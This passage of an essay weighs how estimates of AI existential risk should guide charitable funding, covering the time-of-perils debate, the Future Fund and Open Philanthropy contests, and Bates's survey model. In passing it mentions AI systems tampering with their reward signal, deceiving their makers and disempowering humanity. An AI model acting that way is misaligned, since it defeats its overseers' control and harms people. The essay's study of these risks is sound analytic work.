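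Thorstad makes a similar adjustment to Tarsney's model of space settlement. Instead of letting settlers spread without stopping, he supposes that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to move on, and that the next star is five light years away. The long-term grant then beats the health grant only if civilisation-ending events happen less often than about once every 69,000 years, compared with once every 7,400 years before the adjustment. A donor who thinks a spacefaring humanity would be nearly impossible to destroy would still find this condition easy to accept.

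### Why the danger might pass

The case for prevention now depends heavily on whether the risk will fall, so the reasons to expect a fall matter. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how much it would help. If nations became more united, for example, a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as China or India has now, because each contains over 15% of the world's people. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to 20, but the example above requires the risk itself to fall 2,000-fold.

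Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a rich society should put more of its resources into safety. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has doubts. In the model, the danger comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology, some of which comes from safety research itself. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends as much as it should on safety, and pessimists usually complain that it doesn't.

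Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around other stars might offer more protection. In a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, a commenter, David Mathers, gave at least a 25% chance that a few generations of expansion to other stars would bring the risk below 1 in 100,000 a century, though he also thought people might never bother to go. Even if he is right, expansion could come too late on the pessimist's estimate, because at a risk of 20% a century humanity has only about a 1 in 90 chance of surviving for 2,000 years.

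The most obvious candidate is missing from this list. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. That is understandable, but AI accounts for 10 percentage points of Ord's 1 in 6. If AI is most of the danger and might also settle for good whether humanity is safe, the pessimist has a reason to expect a short dangerous period that Thorstad hasn't answered. (A permanent world dictatorship could also result, so a safe future in this sense is not necessarily a good one.)

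### Is a 1% credence enough?

Thorstad's 2022 paper concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Richard Chappell, in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), replies that it can be probably false and still decide the matter. Suppose we give it a credence of 1% and give constant risk the other 99%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v

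which is 21 times its value under constant risk alone, and about 95% of it comes from the scenario we think is almost certainly wrong. To show that the expected stakes are low, Chappell says, a critic has to show that every high-stakes scenario is vanishingly improbable, or that some equally large danger on the other side cancels it out.

This is correct about expected value, but it means the funder's decision now depends on how likely risk is to fall after this century. If risk stays at 20% per century, the $10 million project that lowers this century's risk by 1 in 50 million saves an expected 1,000 lives, fewer than nets would save for the same money. If risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, the project saves an expected 2 million. The funder should choose the project if their credence in that drop is above about 0.05%. If the later risk were 0.1%, which is easier to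 believe, their credence would have to be above about 0.5%.

One reader of Chappell's post suggested that giving the time of perils a 10% chance also looks overconfident, because it means giving a fair chance to humanity's surviving century after century with hardly any risk. The reader later withdrew the objection because the risk needn't fall suddenly to almost nothing. If it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time humanity has already survived, the expected length of the future is infinite.

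The withdrawal may have been too quick. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The expected number of centuries survived is then ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit, but very slowly. It adds up to only about 16 over the ten million centuries for which the Earth stays habitable. If the risk instead goes 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, the total is about 3,600. A gradual decline in risk can therefore produce a long future without the world suddenly becoming safe, but only if the decline is fast enough, and I can think of no evidence that would distinguish those two rates.

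Thorstad answered in December 2025. He calls Chappell's move the *nontrivial probability gambit*, which means assigning a doubtful claim a modest probability, without giving new evidence for it, and then relying on the size of the stakes to make it matter. The same move could be made for any claim with high enough stakes. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future spends their life tied up and listening to Christmas carols. Nobody should give this a 1% probability merely because it would matter a great deal if true. There are countless such claims about the distant future, and most are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities.

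He thinks the time of perils may be one of them, at least in the versions that produce enormous values. In these versions, the risk is now 10% to 20% a century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will stay that low for a million years or longer. He doesn't find it obvious that we should give this combination a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 1 in 100,000.

Thorstad also warns that the gambit weakens each time it is used. A longtermist may use it for the time of perils, again for a huge population, and again for the view that tiny probabilities should count in full. Three uses at 1% each reduce the expected value to a millionth, so 200v becomes 0.0002v, far less than the project is worth under constant risk. Bostrom's larger numbers could offset many more uses, but the argument would then rely on probabilities so small that some people think a donor may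 ignore them.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He meant the 1% as an illustration, and he was explaining what a critic needs to show, which he thinks the original paper didn't make clear. He argues that a claim's probability isn't negligible just because the arguments for it are inconclusive. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols, and he objects to a rule that requires extensive argument for his starting assumptions but accepts Thorstad's by default. Thorstad answered that academic readers already know how expected value works, and that he hadn't given a probability of his own because his arguments weren't strong enough to support one.

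### The number or the scenario

By this stage the two agree on the arithmetic, and neither is defending a particular number. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell leans towards a 1% risk of existential catastrophe this century and describes his figures as basically made up. The two disagree about how much reason there is to expect lasting safety, and about which of them has to supply that reason. The second question is of little use to a funder, who has to spend the money either way, though it may matter in a philosophy journal.

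Chappell is right that "probably false" leaves the decision open, and Thorstad is right that the size of the stakes is no evidence for the scenario. But the funder in the example has only three of the four claims left to judge, because anyone who worries that a 20% risk makes prevention worthless has already granted the first. The other three are that the risk will fall quickly, fall very far and then stay low for a long time. If the funder gives each of these an 8% chance, assuming the ones before it, the combined credence is about 1 in 2,000, roughly the break-even point. At 20% each, it is 1 in 125, and the project is easily the better choice. At 2% each, it is 1 in 125,000, and nets are better.

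Arguments and evidence could shift those differences, though probably not by much. A detailed account of how AI would make later catastrophes less likely might justify a higher probability of a large fall in risk. Evidence that societies tend to relax their precautions once a danger has faded would justify a lower probability of lasting safety. A more accurate estimate of this century's risk would change neither probability. If the funder's credence in a safe future is well above 1 in 2,000, this project is a better use of money than bed nets whether the present risk is 2% or 20%.

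## Two funders that published the probabilities behind their AI grants

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its estimates about AI, one of its top priorities. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, held a smaller contest on much the same questions in 2023. Both organisations published probabilities relevant to their AI grants and commented on how much depended on those probabilities.

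### What the Future Fund wanted to know

Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, announced the competition. He listed three credences and, for each, the values that would significantly change the fund's thinking.

| Claim | Credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
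| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

A published analysis that moved one of these credences to a threshold would win $500,000, or $1.5 million if it moved the 15% or the 20% below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead said that learning of a mistake would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

He counted AI as AGI if it transformed the world as much as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. The 15% assumes that AGI arrives, so it is not a baseline risk. If it applies to AGI at any date this century, multiplying it by the 60% chance of AGI this century gives a 9% risk from loss of control. The risk from AGI that arrives by 2043 is 3%. Neither figure includes the risk that people use AI to seize permanent power, which the fund also worried about.

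Beckstead described the probabilities as fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed, well-confirmed models. To estimate when AGI would arrive, he blended several rough models, which gave about twice as much probability per year at the start of the period as at the end of the century. The probabilities were his own and, according to a footnote, did not necessarily represent the views of the fund's team or its funders. An essay could therefore have persuaded him without persuading everyone who had to agree to a change of direction.

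Each threshold is either about half the current estimate or slightly more than double it. A probability of 60% can't double, which would explain the missing threshold. Beckstead wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. But halving or doubling the probability would not change what a donor like Shivani funds, because she found AI safety 35,000 times as effective as malaria nets.

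A factor of two in the AI risk estimate matters more to a fund that divides its money between AI and other ways of protecting the future. Suppose the fund has $300 million for AI and pandemics, and each doubling of either budget adds the same benefit as the previous doubling. The best split is then proportional to each cause's importance. If the two start equally important, each gets $150 million. Lowering the AI risk estimate from 15% to 7%, with everything else unchanged, cuts the AI budget to about $95 million, and raising it to 35% increases the budget to $210 million. Even a modest change in the estimate shifts some of the money, and there is no single break-even probability at which all of it moves.

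None of the three questions is about how much a grant would lower the risk. Beckstead thought the fund might be right to worry about AI but be working on the wrong aspects of the problem. Refining the 15% estimate would do little to reveal that mistake, because when two projects each remove a fraction of the same risk, the size of that risk doesn't affect which project removes more. The 2043 estimate could help more, because training students who will start research in ten years is less useful if AGI arrives in five.

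### What a change of mind is worth

The prizes were a way to buy information. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision.

Suppose the fund plans to spend $300 million on AI, and there is a 10% chance that an essay shows AI grants do only half as much good per dollar as the best alternative. If that happens, the $300 million would achieve only what $150 million could achieve elsewhere. Moving the money gains the equivalent of $150 million in alternative grants, so before the essay arrives, the information is worth

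0.10 × $150 million = $15 million

The prize looks cheap by comparison, because the fund pays it only if it changes its mind. A 10% chance of paying $1.5 million has an expected cost of $150,000. The fund had also promised at least six smaller awards, worth $195,000 in total, even if nobody changed its mind. If changing its mind would gain $150 million, a chance of slightly more than 1 in 800 of doing so would cover those awards.

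The $15 million figure assumes that the fund can move all its money without running out of good alternatives. In the example with AI and pandemics, the fund would move only $55 million if it learned that the risk is 7%. The new split would do as much good as adding $21 million, or 7%, to the budget, so a 10% chance of learning this is worth about $2.1 million. That is still much more than the expected cost of a prize, but the fund gains nothing from the prize if the essay would have appeared anyway.

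The fund also has to be right when it changes its mind. Suppose an essay persuades it to move $300 million out of AI when AI grants do twice as much good as the alternative. The move loses as much good as $300 million in alternative grants would do, which is twice what the fund gains when a similar essay is correct. If more than a third of such changes were mistakes, the competition would do more harm than good.

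The fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, review some of the entries as a check on its judgement. If the panel thought an entry deserved a large prize that the fund had refused, its author could receive $200,000. This gave some protection against the fund being too stubborn, but did not guard against it being too easily persuaded.

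FTX, which funded the Future Fund, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the competition closed. The fund's team resigned, and its grants on AI and everything else ended. None of Beckstead's probabilities covered the failure of FTX. He added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

One entrant in the competition gave an estimate low enough to qualify for the largest prize. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argues that people who multiply single best guesses overlook how uncertain those guesses are. Bates took the steps from a model by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each answer is conditional on AGI existing and the earlier steps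 having happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AGI that does what its makers intend is much harder to build than attractive but unsafe AGI | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to cause great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
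| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each is the product of six answers, one to each question, which could come from different people. The risk is below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about one in twenty.

A low answer affects the product more than a high answer can. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a probability of about 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise it, even at 100%. Bates borrowed the technique from a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none.

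The headline figure of 1.6% is a *geometric mean*, while the ordinary average of Bates's forecasts was about 9.6%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 2% and 50% it is 10%, while the ordinary average is 26%. For 5,000 forecasts, it is the 5,000th root of their product.

Readers objected that a funder should use the ordinary average. Suppose a fair coin flip determined whether we face a 2% risk or a 50% risk, and we can't see the result. In 1,000 worlds like ours, we should expect 10 catastrophes among the 500 safer worlds and 250 among the other 500, for a total rate of 26%. Somebody who bets at 10%, the geometric mean of the two probabilities, will lose money. Bates uses the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 12.5%, but the same objection applies.

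Geometric means are better suited to combining several forecasters' opinions about one event, and they have done well in some tests of this. But the Future Fund had asked for fair betting odds. Bates's result is too high to meet the 7% threshold if it is 9.6%, but low enough to meet the 3% threshold for the $1.5 million prize if it is 1.6%. Bates acknowledged that the choice of mean was disputable and did not want readers to overemphasize the 1.6%.

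Mixing different people's answers also lowers the ordinary average if pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 90%. Their own estimates of the final risk are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers gives four possible products, 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary average was about 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

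Bates's result also depends on the model's assumptions that there is a single AGI and that every step must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If humanity has to contain one AGI after another, or if there are several routes to disaster, a low probability at one step no longer makes catastrophe unlikely. Bates raised the problem of repeated AGIs but left it for a later essay.

### When the spread matters

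Even if we set the 1.6% aside, Bates raises a good question about whether funders should care how widely the estimates are spread if the average stays the same.

For a single grant considered alone, a funder's uncertainty about the risk often doesn't change the decision if its average estimate stays the same. Suppose a $100 million AI programme does as much good as $100 million in alternative grants when the risk is 10%, and its value rises in proportion to the risk. A funder who is sure that the risk is 15% expects the programme to do as much good as $150 million in alternative grants. A funder who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29% expects the same, since the programme is worth $10 million in alternative grants in one case and $290 million in the other. Both funders should therefore choose the programme over the alternative.

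They should disagree about research into which case is true. If the uncertain funder could find out first, they would choose the alternative at 1% and the AI programme at 29%. The average result would then be worth

½ × $100 million + ½ × $290 million = $195 million

so the research is worth up to $45 million. To the funder who is sure of 15% it is worth nothing, because it couldn't change their decision.

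The spread also matters if the programme works better in one case than the other. The risk might be 29% because AGI is nearly impossible to control. If the programme doesn't reduce the risk in that case, its expected value falls from $150 million to $5 million, and the funder should choose the alternative even though the average risk is still 15%.

Bates recommends preparing separate strategies for a high-risk world and a low-risk one, and spending much more to find out which one we live in. In a high-risk world, it might make sense to give up many of AI's economic benefits. In a low-risk world, governments might treat AI more like natural pandemics, taking few precautions but mounting a large response if something goes wrong. Bates considers the most useful question to study to be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. If the chance of containing it is about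 60% or better, we very probably live in a low-risk world.

This advice treats differences of opinion in the survey as differences between possible worlds, some riskier than others. The 42 people may disagree about a hidden fact that research could uncover, or they may be making different guesses about decisions that nobody has made yet. In the second case, there is no high-risk world to discover, though funders may be able to influence the decisions.

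Bates thinks AI safety should still receive funding despite the low estimate. Bates expects most projects that were cost-effective before the analysis to remain so, because few people have worked on the problem and there are still cheap opportunities.

### Open Philanthropy's 10%

Open Philanthropy became interested in global catastrophes before it had credible estimates of their likelihood. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief investigation, it wrote that it had none, but that some of the risks seemed "non-trivial". It roughly estimated the risk of natural catastrophes at one in a million per century, based on the frequency of mass extinctions, and said it could readily believe a number ten or a hundred times higher or lower. It guessed that the danger from new technologies was significantly greater, but gave no figure. Carl Shulman, one of two people it consulted, warned that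 published predictions may be too high, because people who believe the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

Two years later the organisation decided to make AI a major priority, and this time its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a probability. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10% chance that *transformative AI* would arrive within 20 years. He defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is broader than AGI, since an AI that only accelerated scientific research could qualify.

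He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave limited weight to expert surveys because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to detailed conversations with three AI researchers he knew well, though he acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample and later listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations.

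The 10% is the probability that a technology will be developed, not of a catastrophe. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on the whole. He didn't think the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was high, but he put no number on it. He also didn't estimate how much any grant would reduce the danger. Although he described the organisation as working within an expected-value framework, readers can't calculate an expected value from the figures he published.

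Karnofsky wrote that if he had thought there was a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI would still have been important enough to be one of the organisation's focus areas, but he would have given it a lower priority. By his account, the 10% estimate affected how much effort AI received that year rather than whether it received any. That effort was mainly senior staff time, because he wasn't sure the organisation would find large grants to make. He did not say what he would have done at 1% or 5%.

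He had long considered AI risk important and neglected. His biggest reservation was that he suspected future systems would be too different for current technical research to help. The prospect of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that objection, since research done in 2016 was more likely to apply to systems built by 2036. Conversations about specific technical problems, such as an AI learning to tamper with the signal meant to reward it for good behaviour, weakened it further.

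The 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years therefore made the danger more urgent and current research more likely to be relevant. If today's research helps only when transformative AI arrives within that period, lowering the chance from 10% to 1% makes the research a tenth as valuable, even if the total risk over all future time stays the same.

Before committing, the organisation asked 35 AI researchers to discuss the plans and spoke with 25 of them. Karnofsky reported that these conversations made the staff slightly more positive. But he also thought the work could do harm, for instance by encouraging alarming media coverage that led to bad regulation.

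### Separate money for separate worldviews

Later in 2016 Open Philanthropy explained why it did not put all its money into whatever had the highest expected value by its best guess. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) pointed out that many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions, such as how much the suffering of chickens matters. A worldview here is a set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, for example to global health, animal welfare or the prevention of global catastrophes. Karnofsky defined the organisation's policy as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible".

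The probability of catastrophe has less influence under this policy. Once a foundation has reserved money for global health, a higher estimate of AI risk doesn't reduce that money. The estimate can still affect how the foundation divides the rest among catastrophic risks. But the foundation has to decide how plausible each worldview is and how much money that justifies, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk from AI.

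Open Philanthropy acknowledged a drawback of the policy at the time. With perfect information and perfect insight into its values, it would probably find some worldviews much better guides than others, in which case dividing the money would mean giving some of it to clearly worse causes. In a later update, it described a tentative approach to dividing the money but said it was still far from having a complete framework.

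Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed sum every year, because this can imply that preventing a catastrophe is worth a very different number of lives from one year to the next. Suppose $1 million spent on nets saves 200 lives in either year. The same amount spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million this year but only by 1 in 4 million next year, perhaps because other donors have taken the best opportunities. The funder could move $1 million from nets to AI safety this year and $2 million from AI safety to nets next year. Over the two years, this would save 200 more lives and lower the risk by an extra 1 in 2 million. Everyone should prefer this, however they weigh present people against future people.

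To find this improvement, the funder needs to know how much each grant lowers the risk, at least relative to grants in other years. It doesn't need to decide how many lives a one-in-a-million reduction is worth. Sempere accepts that finding such improvements would take more estimation work, and that a version of the policy in which worldviews can trade would probably avoid the problem.

### A contest in a divided organisation

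Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered six prizes totaling $225,000 for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the probability that humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe. They described the contest as a successor to the Future Fund's and hoped its smaller prizes would encourage people to publish essays they had left half-finished when the Future Fund collapsed.

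The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from its longtermist and global health teams. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), their credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two values at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their credences in catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which extends beyond both of the Future Fund's thresholds.

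A judge who held both of the lowest credences would put the risk from AGI that arrives by 2043 at 0.5%, and one who held both of the highest would put it at 22.5%. On Eli Lifland's assumption about what $1 billion of AI safety work achieves, the break-even risk for a donor who counts only people alive today was 0.75%. So if the judges had extinction in mind, the most optimistic and most pessimistic might disagree about whether AI safety or nets did more good for the present generation, though risk from AGI that arrives after 2043 could change the optimist's answer. Yet both worked for an organisation that funded AI safety and nets from separate budgets, which meant it didn't have to settle on one number.

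The contest's rules allowed for Bates's point about spread. An essay could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution. Open Philanthropy said such a change might have strategic implications even if the central estimate stayed the same. An essay could also win by showing what further research would be valuable. In the later rounds, the judges gave two-thirds of the weight to new considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third to clearer concepts.

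Bates won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest with 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Most of the other winning essays gave reasons for less concern. One argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AGI within 30 years, and another that AI systems that deceive their makers have a less than 1% chance of arising by default. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

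These awards do not show that the judges now thought the risk was lower. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He announced no new estimate and no change in grants. According to an editor's note on Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an older investigation with a similar title to Karnofsky's essay, the organisation has since updated its thinking. The note does not connect this to the contest.

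The contest could still have been worth the $225,000 spent on prizes. Making $22.5 million of grants 1% more effective would have covered that cost. Choosing better projects within AI safety could achieve this without changing the total budget or the judges' estimates of the risk.

### Did the estimates move the money?

The Future Fund's estimate for AGI by 2043 is the easiest of its three to test, because forecasts of AGI change as AI advances. Beckstead gave AGI roughly a 1% chance of arriving in each of the early years, so four years without it would lower his 20% estimate to about 17%. Time alone wouldn't lower the estimate to the 10% threshold until about 2034. To reach the 45% threshold, he would need evidence that AGI was closer than he had thought. A funder who now considers AGI by 2043 more likely than not is above that threshold.

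If that threshold were passed, the risk from AGI arriving by 2043 would rise from 3% to at least 6.75%, assuming the 15% stays the same. The risk for the whole century would change less, because it was already 9% and can't exceed 15% even if AGI is certain to arrive by 2100. Earlier AGI is therefore a stronger reason to choose projects that produce results soon than to take money from other causes. For a donor who counts only people alive today, it is some reason to do both.

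Coefficient Giving's support for global health has grown since the contest. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it planned to give $300 million to the charities GiveWell recommends from 2023 through 2025. Its joint commitment with Good Ventures for 2026 through 2028 is $4.5 billion, 15 times as much. If a higher estimate of AI risk drew money away from malaria nets during this period, other factors more than offset the loss.

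The organisation still gives the same kind of reason for dividing its money as it did in 2016. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an updated statement of the policy, says that the organisation finds several worldviews plausible and thinks none of them is clearly much better than the rest. This would explain why a rising estimate of AI risk need not reduce spending on health. But the estimate could still have strongly influenced funding despite the larger commitment to health, because if the total budget grew, AI grants could have grown even faster than health grants.

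Larger AI grants from Open Philanthropy wouldn't prove that its estimate of the risk had caused the increase. When the Future Fund closed, AI safety organisations lost a large source of money, so each dollar from another funder could do more good. That gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more even if its estimate stayed the same. More applicants or better projects would also have been reasons to give more.

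Karnofsky's statement about the 10% is better evidence that the probability affected his decision, because he said what he would have done if it had been negligible. But he was explaining a decision he had already made, and people are often wrong about what would have changed their minds. In a stronger test, a funder would publish its estimates and planned budgets, say in advance how the budgets would change at other estimates, and then report what it did. The Future Fund did part of this by publishing its thresholds, but it closed before awarding a prize.

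## Is anything between 1% and 99% the same to a funder of AI safety?

The Future Fund expected to change its plans if its estimates roughly halved or doubled. The LessWrong forum user harsimony thinks funders need far less precision. In *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony argues that it hardly matters where between 1% and 99% the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI lies.

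One reason to treat 1% and 99% alike is that nuclear war, pandemics and the other dangers each seem less than 1% likely to cause an existential catastrophe this century, so AI would be the largest risk even at 1%. The other is that people working on AI safety probably need to try as many things as possible, and quickly, whatever the probability. Harsimony asks readers to name a project they would fund at 90–99% but rule out at 1–10%, or the reverse.

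Carl Shulman, who wrote the case for government spending with Thornley, replied that his experience of setting priorities had taught him the opposite. He would happily take robust, widely credible estimates of the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. Such estimates help funders set budgets for different causes and decide how good a grant has to be. They also show whether some actions help or harm. A government has a reason to race if it mainly fears a rival getting AGI first, but a reason to slow down if it mainly fears losing control of its own AGI. The relative size of these two dangers also affects how long a company will delay a release for safety tests.

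This surprised harsimony, who answered that in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would already make researchers, companies and governments very cautious. But Shulman was thinking about how to persuade the ones we have. His preference is also defensible. On Eli Lifland's assumption that $1 billion of AI safety work removes 0.33% of the risk, $3 billion removes about 1%. A credible figure would be worth more than that $3 billion of work if it had a one in ten chance of leading governments and companies to take precautions that removed more than a tenth of the risk. But they would have to believe it, and nobody knows how to produce a figure that would convince them all. A funder who privately raises their estimate from 10% to 12% gets no such benefit.

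Another reader, Dagon, doubted the 1% figure. People disagree about whether the risk is well over 1% or closer to 0.1%, and some mean the next 10 years while others mean the next 80. It also isn't obvious that every other risk is below 1%. Toby Ord puts engineered pandemics at 3%, so if he is right, an AI risk of 1% would not be the largest. Dagon added that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because it also matters how much a funder can change it.

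Harsimony agreed about that and accepted Dagon's wording that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably doesn't matter. This is a significant concession, because 1% and 10% are an order of magnitude apart.

### Nine percentage points

To argue that the initial level of risk doesn't matter, harsimony compares cutting it from 10% to 1% with cutting it from 99% to 90%, and claims that either cut would multiply the expected value of the future by ten.

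Cutting the risk of catastrophe by nine percentage points raises the future's expected value by a larger proportion when the risk starts higher. If the future is worth V when humanity survives and nothing when it doesn't, its expected value is V times the chance of survival. Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% raises that chance from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the chance from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth.

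The slip matters less than it may seem, because both cuts add nine percentage points to the probability of survival. That is worth 0.09V, so a funder who maximises expected value should pay the same for either. But no project is guaranteed to add nine points, so the funder has to work out how many points the same project would add at each level of risk.

In one respect the two cuts really are equal. The odds of catastrophe fall from 1:9 to 1:99 in one case and from 99:1 to 9:1 in the other, by a factor of 11 both times. Perhaps projects tend to work like this, changing the odds by a fixed proportion. When catastrophe is very unlikely, there is little left to prevent. When it is almost certain, solving one problem rarely saves anyone, because several others are waiting. A project that cuts the odds by a small fraction f then lowers the risk by about

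f × p × (1 − p)

which is largest when p is 50%. The table compares a project that cuts the odds by 1% with one that removes 1% of the risk itself, as in the formula p × f × L.

| Baseline risk | Points gained by removing 1% of the risk | Points gained by cutting the odds by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

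If the project removes a fixed share of the risk, it is worth 99 times as much at 99% as at 1%. If it cuts the odds by a small fixed share, it is worth about the same at 1% and 99%, and about 25 times as much at 50%. Harsimony's claim that the starting point doesn't matter is therefore right about 1% and 99% under the second assumption, but wrong about 50% under both.

These differences don't always change a decision. Suppose a donor counts only people alive today, and $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by Lifland's 0.33%. The work then saves more lives than malaria nets at any risk of catastrophe between about 0.8% and 99.2%, which is almost exactly harsimony's range. The match is a coincidence, and if the work were only a tenth as effective, the range would shrink to between 8% and 92%.

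### How fine an estimate a funder needs

In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Mo Putera asked whether people need to know only which side of a single threshold p(doom) falls on, its order of magnitude, or something finer, and which actions the estimate would change. Putera had found that people planning AI governance needed only a very coarse estimate of when AGI will arrive, since one set of actions suits AGI before about 2030 and another suits AGI after it. When the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith raised his own estimate of p(doom) from about 5% to more than 10%, Putera couldn't tell whether Carlsmith's recommendations had changed.

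Putera expected the answer that it depends on the decision, but wanted concrete cases. Harsimony is right about a funder ranking projects that each remove a fixed fraction of the same risk. That funder doesn't need to estimate the baseline risk, because it cancels out of the comparison.

Dividing money between causes requires a more precise probability. Suppose the earlier fund, with $300 million for AI and pandemics, puts the risk from pandemics at Ord's 3%. If each doubling of either budget cuts the risk it addresses by the same small proportion, the fund should split its money in the ratio of the two risks. AI should get $75 million if its risk is 1%, $231 million at 10%, $283 million at 50% and $291 million at 99%. The fund badly needs to know whether the AI risk is nearer 1% or 10%, since more than half its budget depends on it. The difference between 50% and 99% moves only $8 million,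 so the fund can almost ignore it.

The amount society should be willing to pay follows a similar pattern. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, people in a fast-growing AI economy face a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if they escape that, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They should be willing to give up about 25% of their consumption every year to remove both risks. If both chances are 10%, they should be willing to give up about 94%, and higher risks can raise that share by only about 6 more percentage points.

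Funders may also need an estimate to choose between strategies, which answers harsimony's challenge. Suppose controlling advanced AI is either fairly easy, with a 5% risk, or very hard, with a 95% risk. One grant would improve safety tests, removing a tenth of the risk if control is easy and none if it is hard. Another would prepare for an international halt to AI development, removing a hundredth of the risk in either case.

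| | Control is easy (risk 5%) | Control is hard (risk 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better safety tests | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Preparing a halt | 0.05 points | 0.95 points |

The two grants are equally good when the funder gives "hard" a 32% chance, which makes the overall risk about 34%. At an overall risk of 10%, the tests are nearly five times as good as preparing the halt. At 60%, preparing the halt is about three times as good as the tests. So the funder needs to know only whether the risk is above or below about a third, and many people would be confident of that. Bates's advice to prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds depends on such differences. Putera had not seen another model of p(doom) that led to recommendations as concrete.

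Harsimony would presumably fund both grants and give more money to the more promising one. That is sensible for a large foundation, but the split would still be very different at 10% than at 60%. A donor with money for only one grant would have to choose.

The time left before a catastrophe can matter more than whether its probability is 1% or 99%. A reader of harsimony's post compares humanity to someone in a car with failed brakes, heading down a steep road towards a cliff. What is worth trying depends on whether there is one minute left or ten days, but not on the exact chance of dying in the fall, as long as everyone in the car agrees it is high enough to worry about. This reasoning applies if the passengers only want to stop the car, but not if they also want to get somewhere and must decide how fast to drive.

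### Speeding AI up or slowing it down

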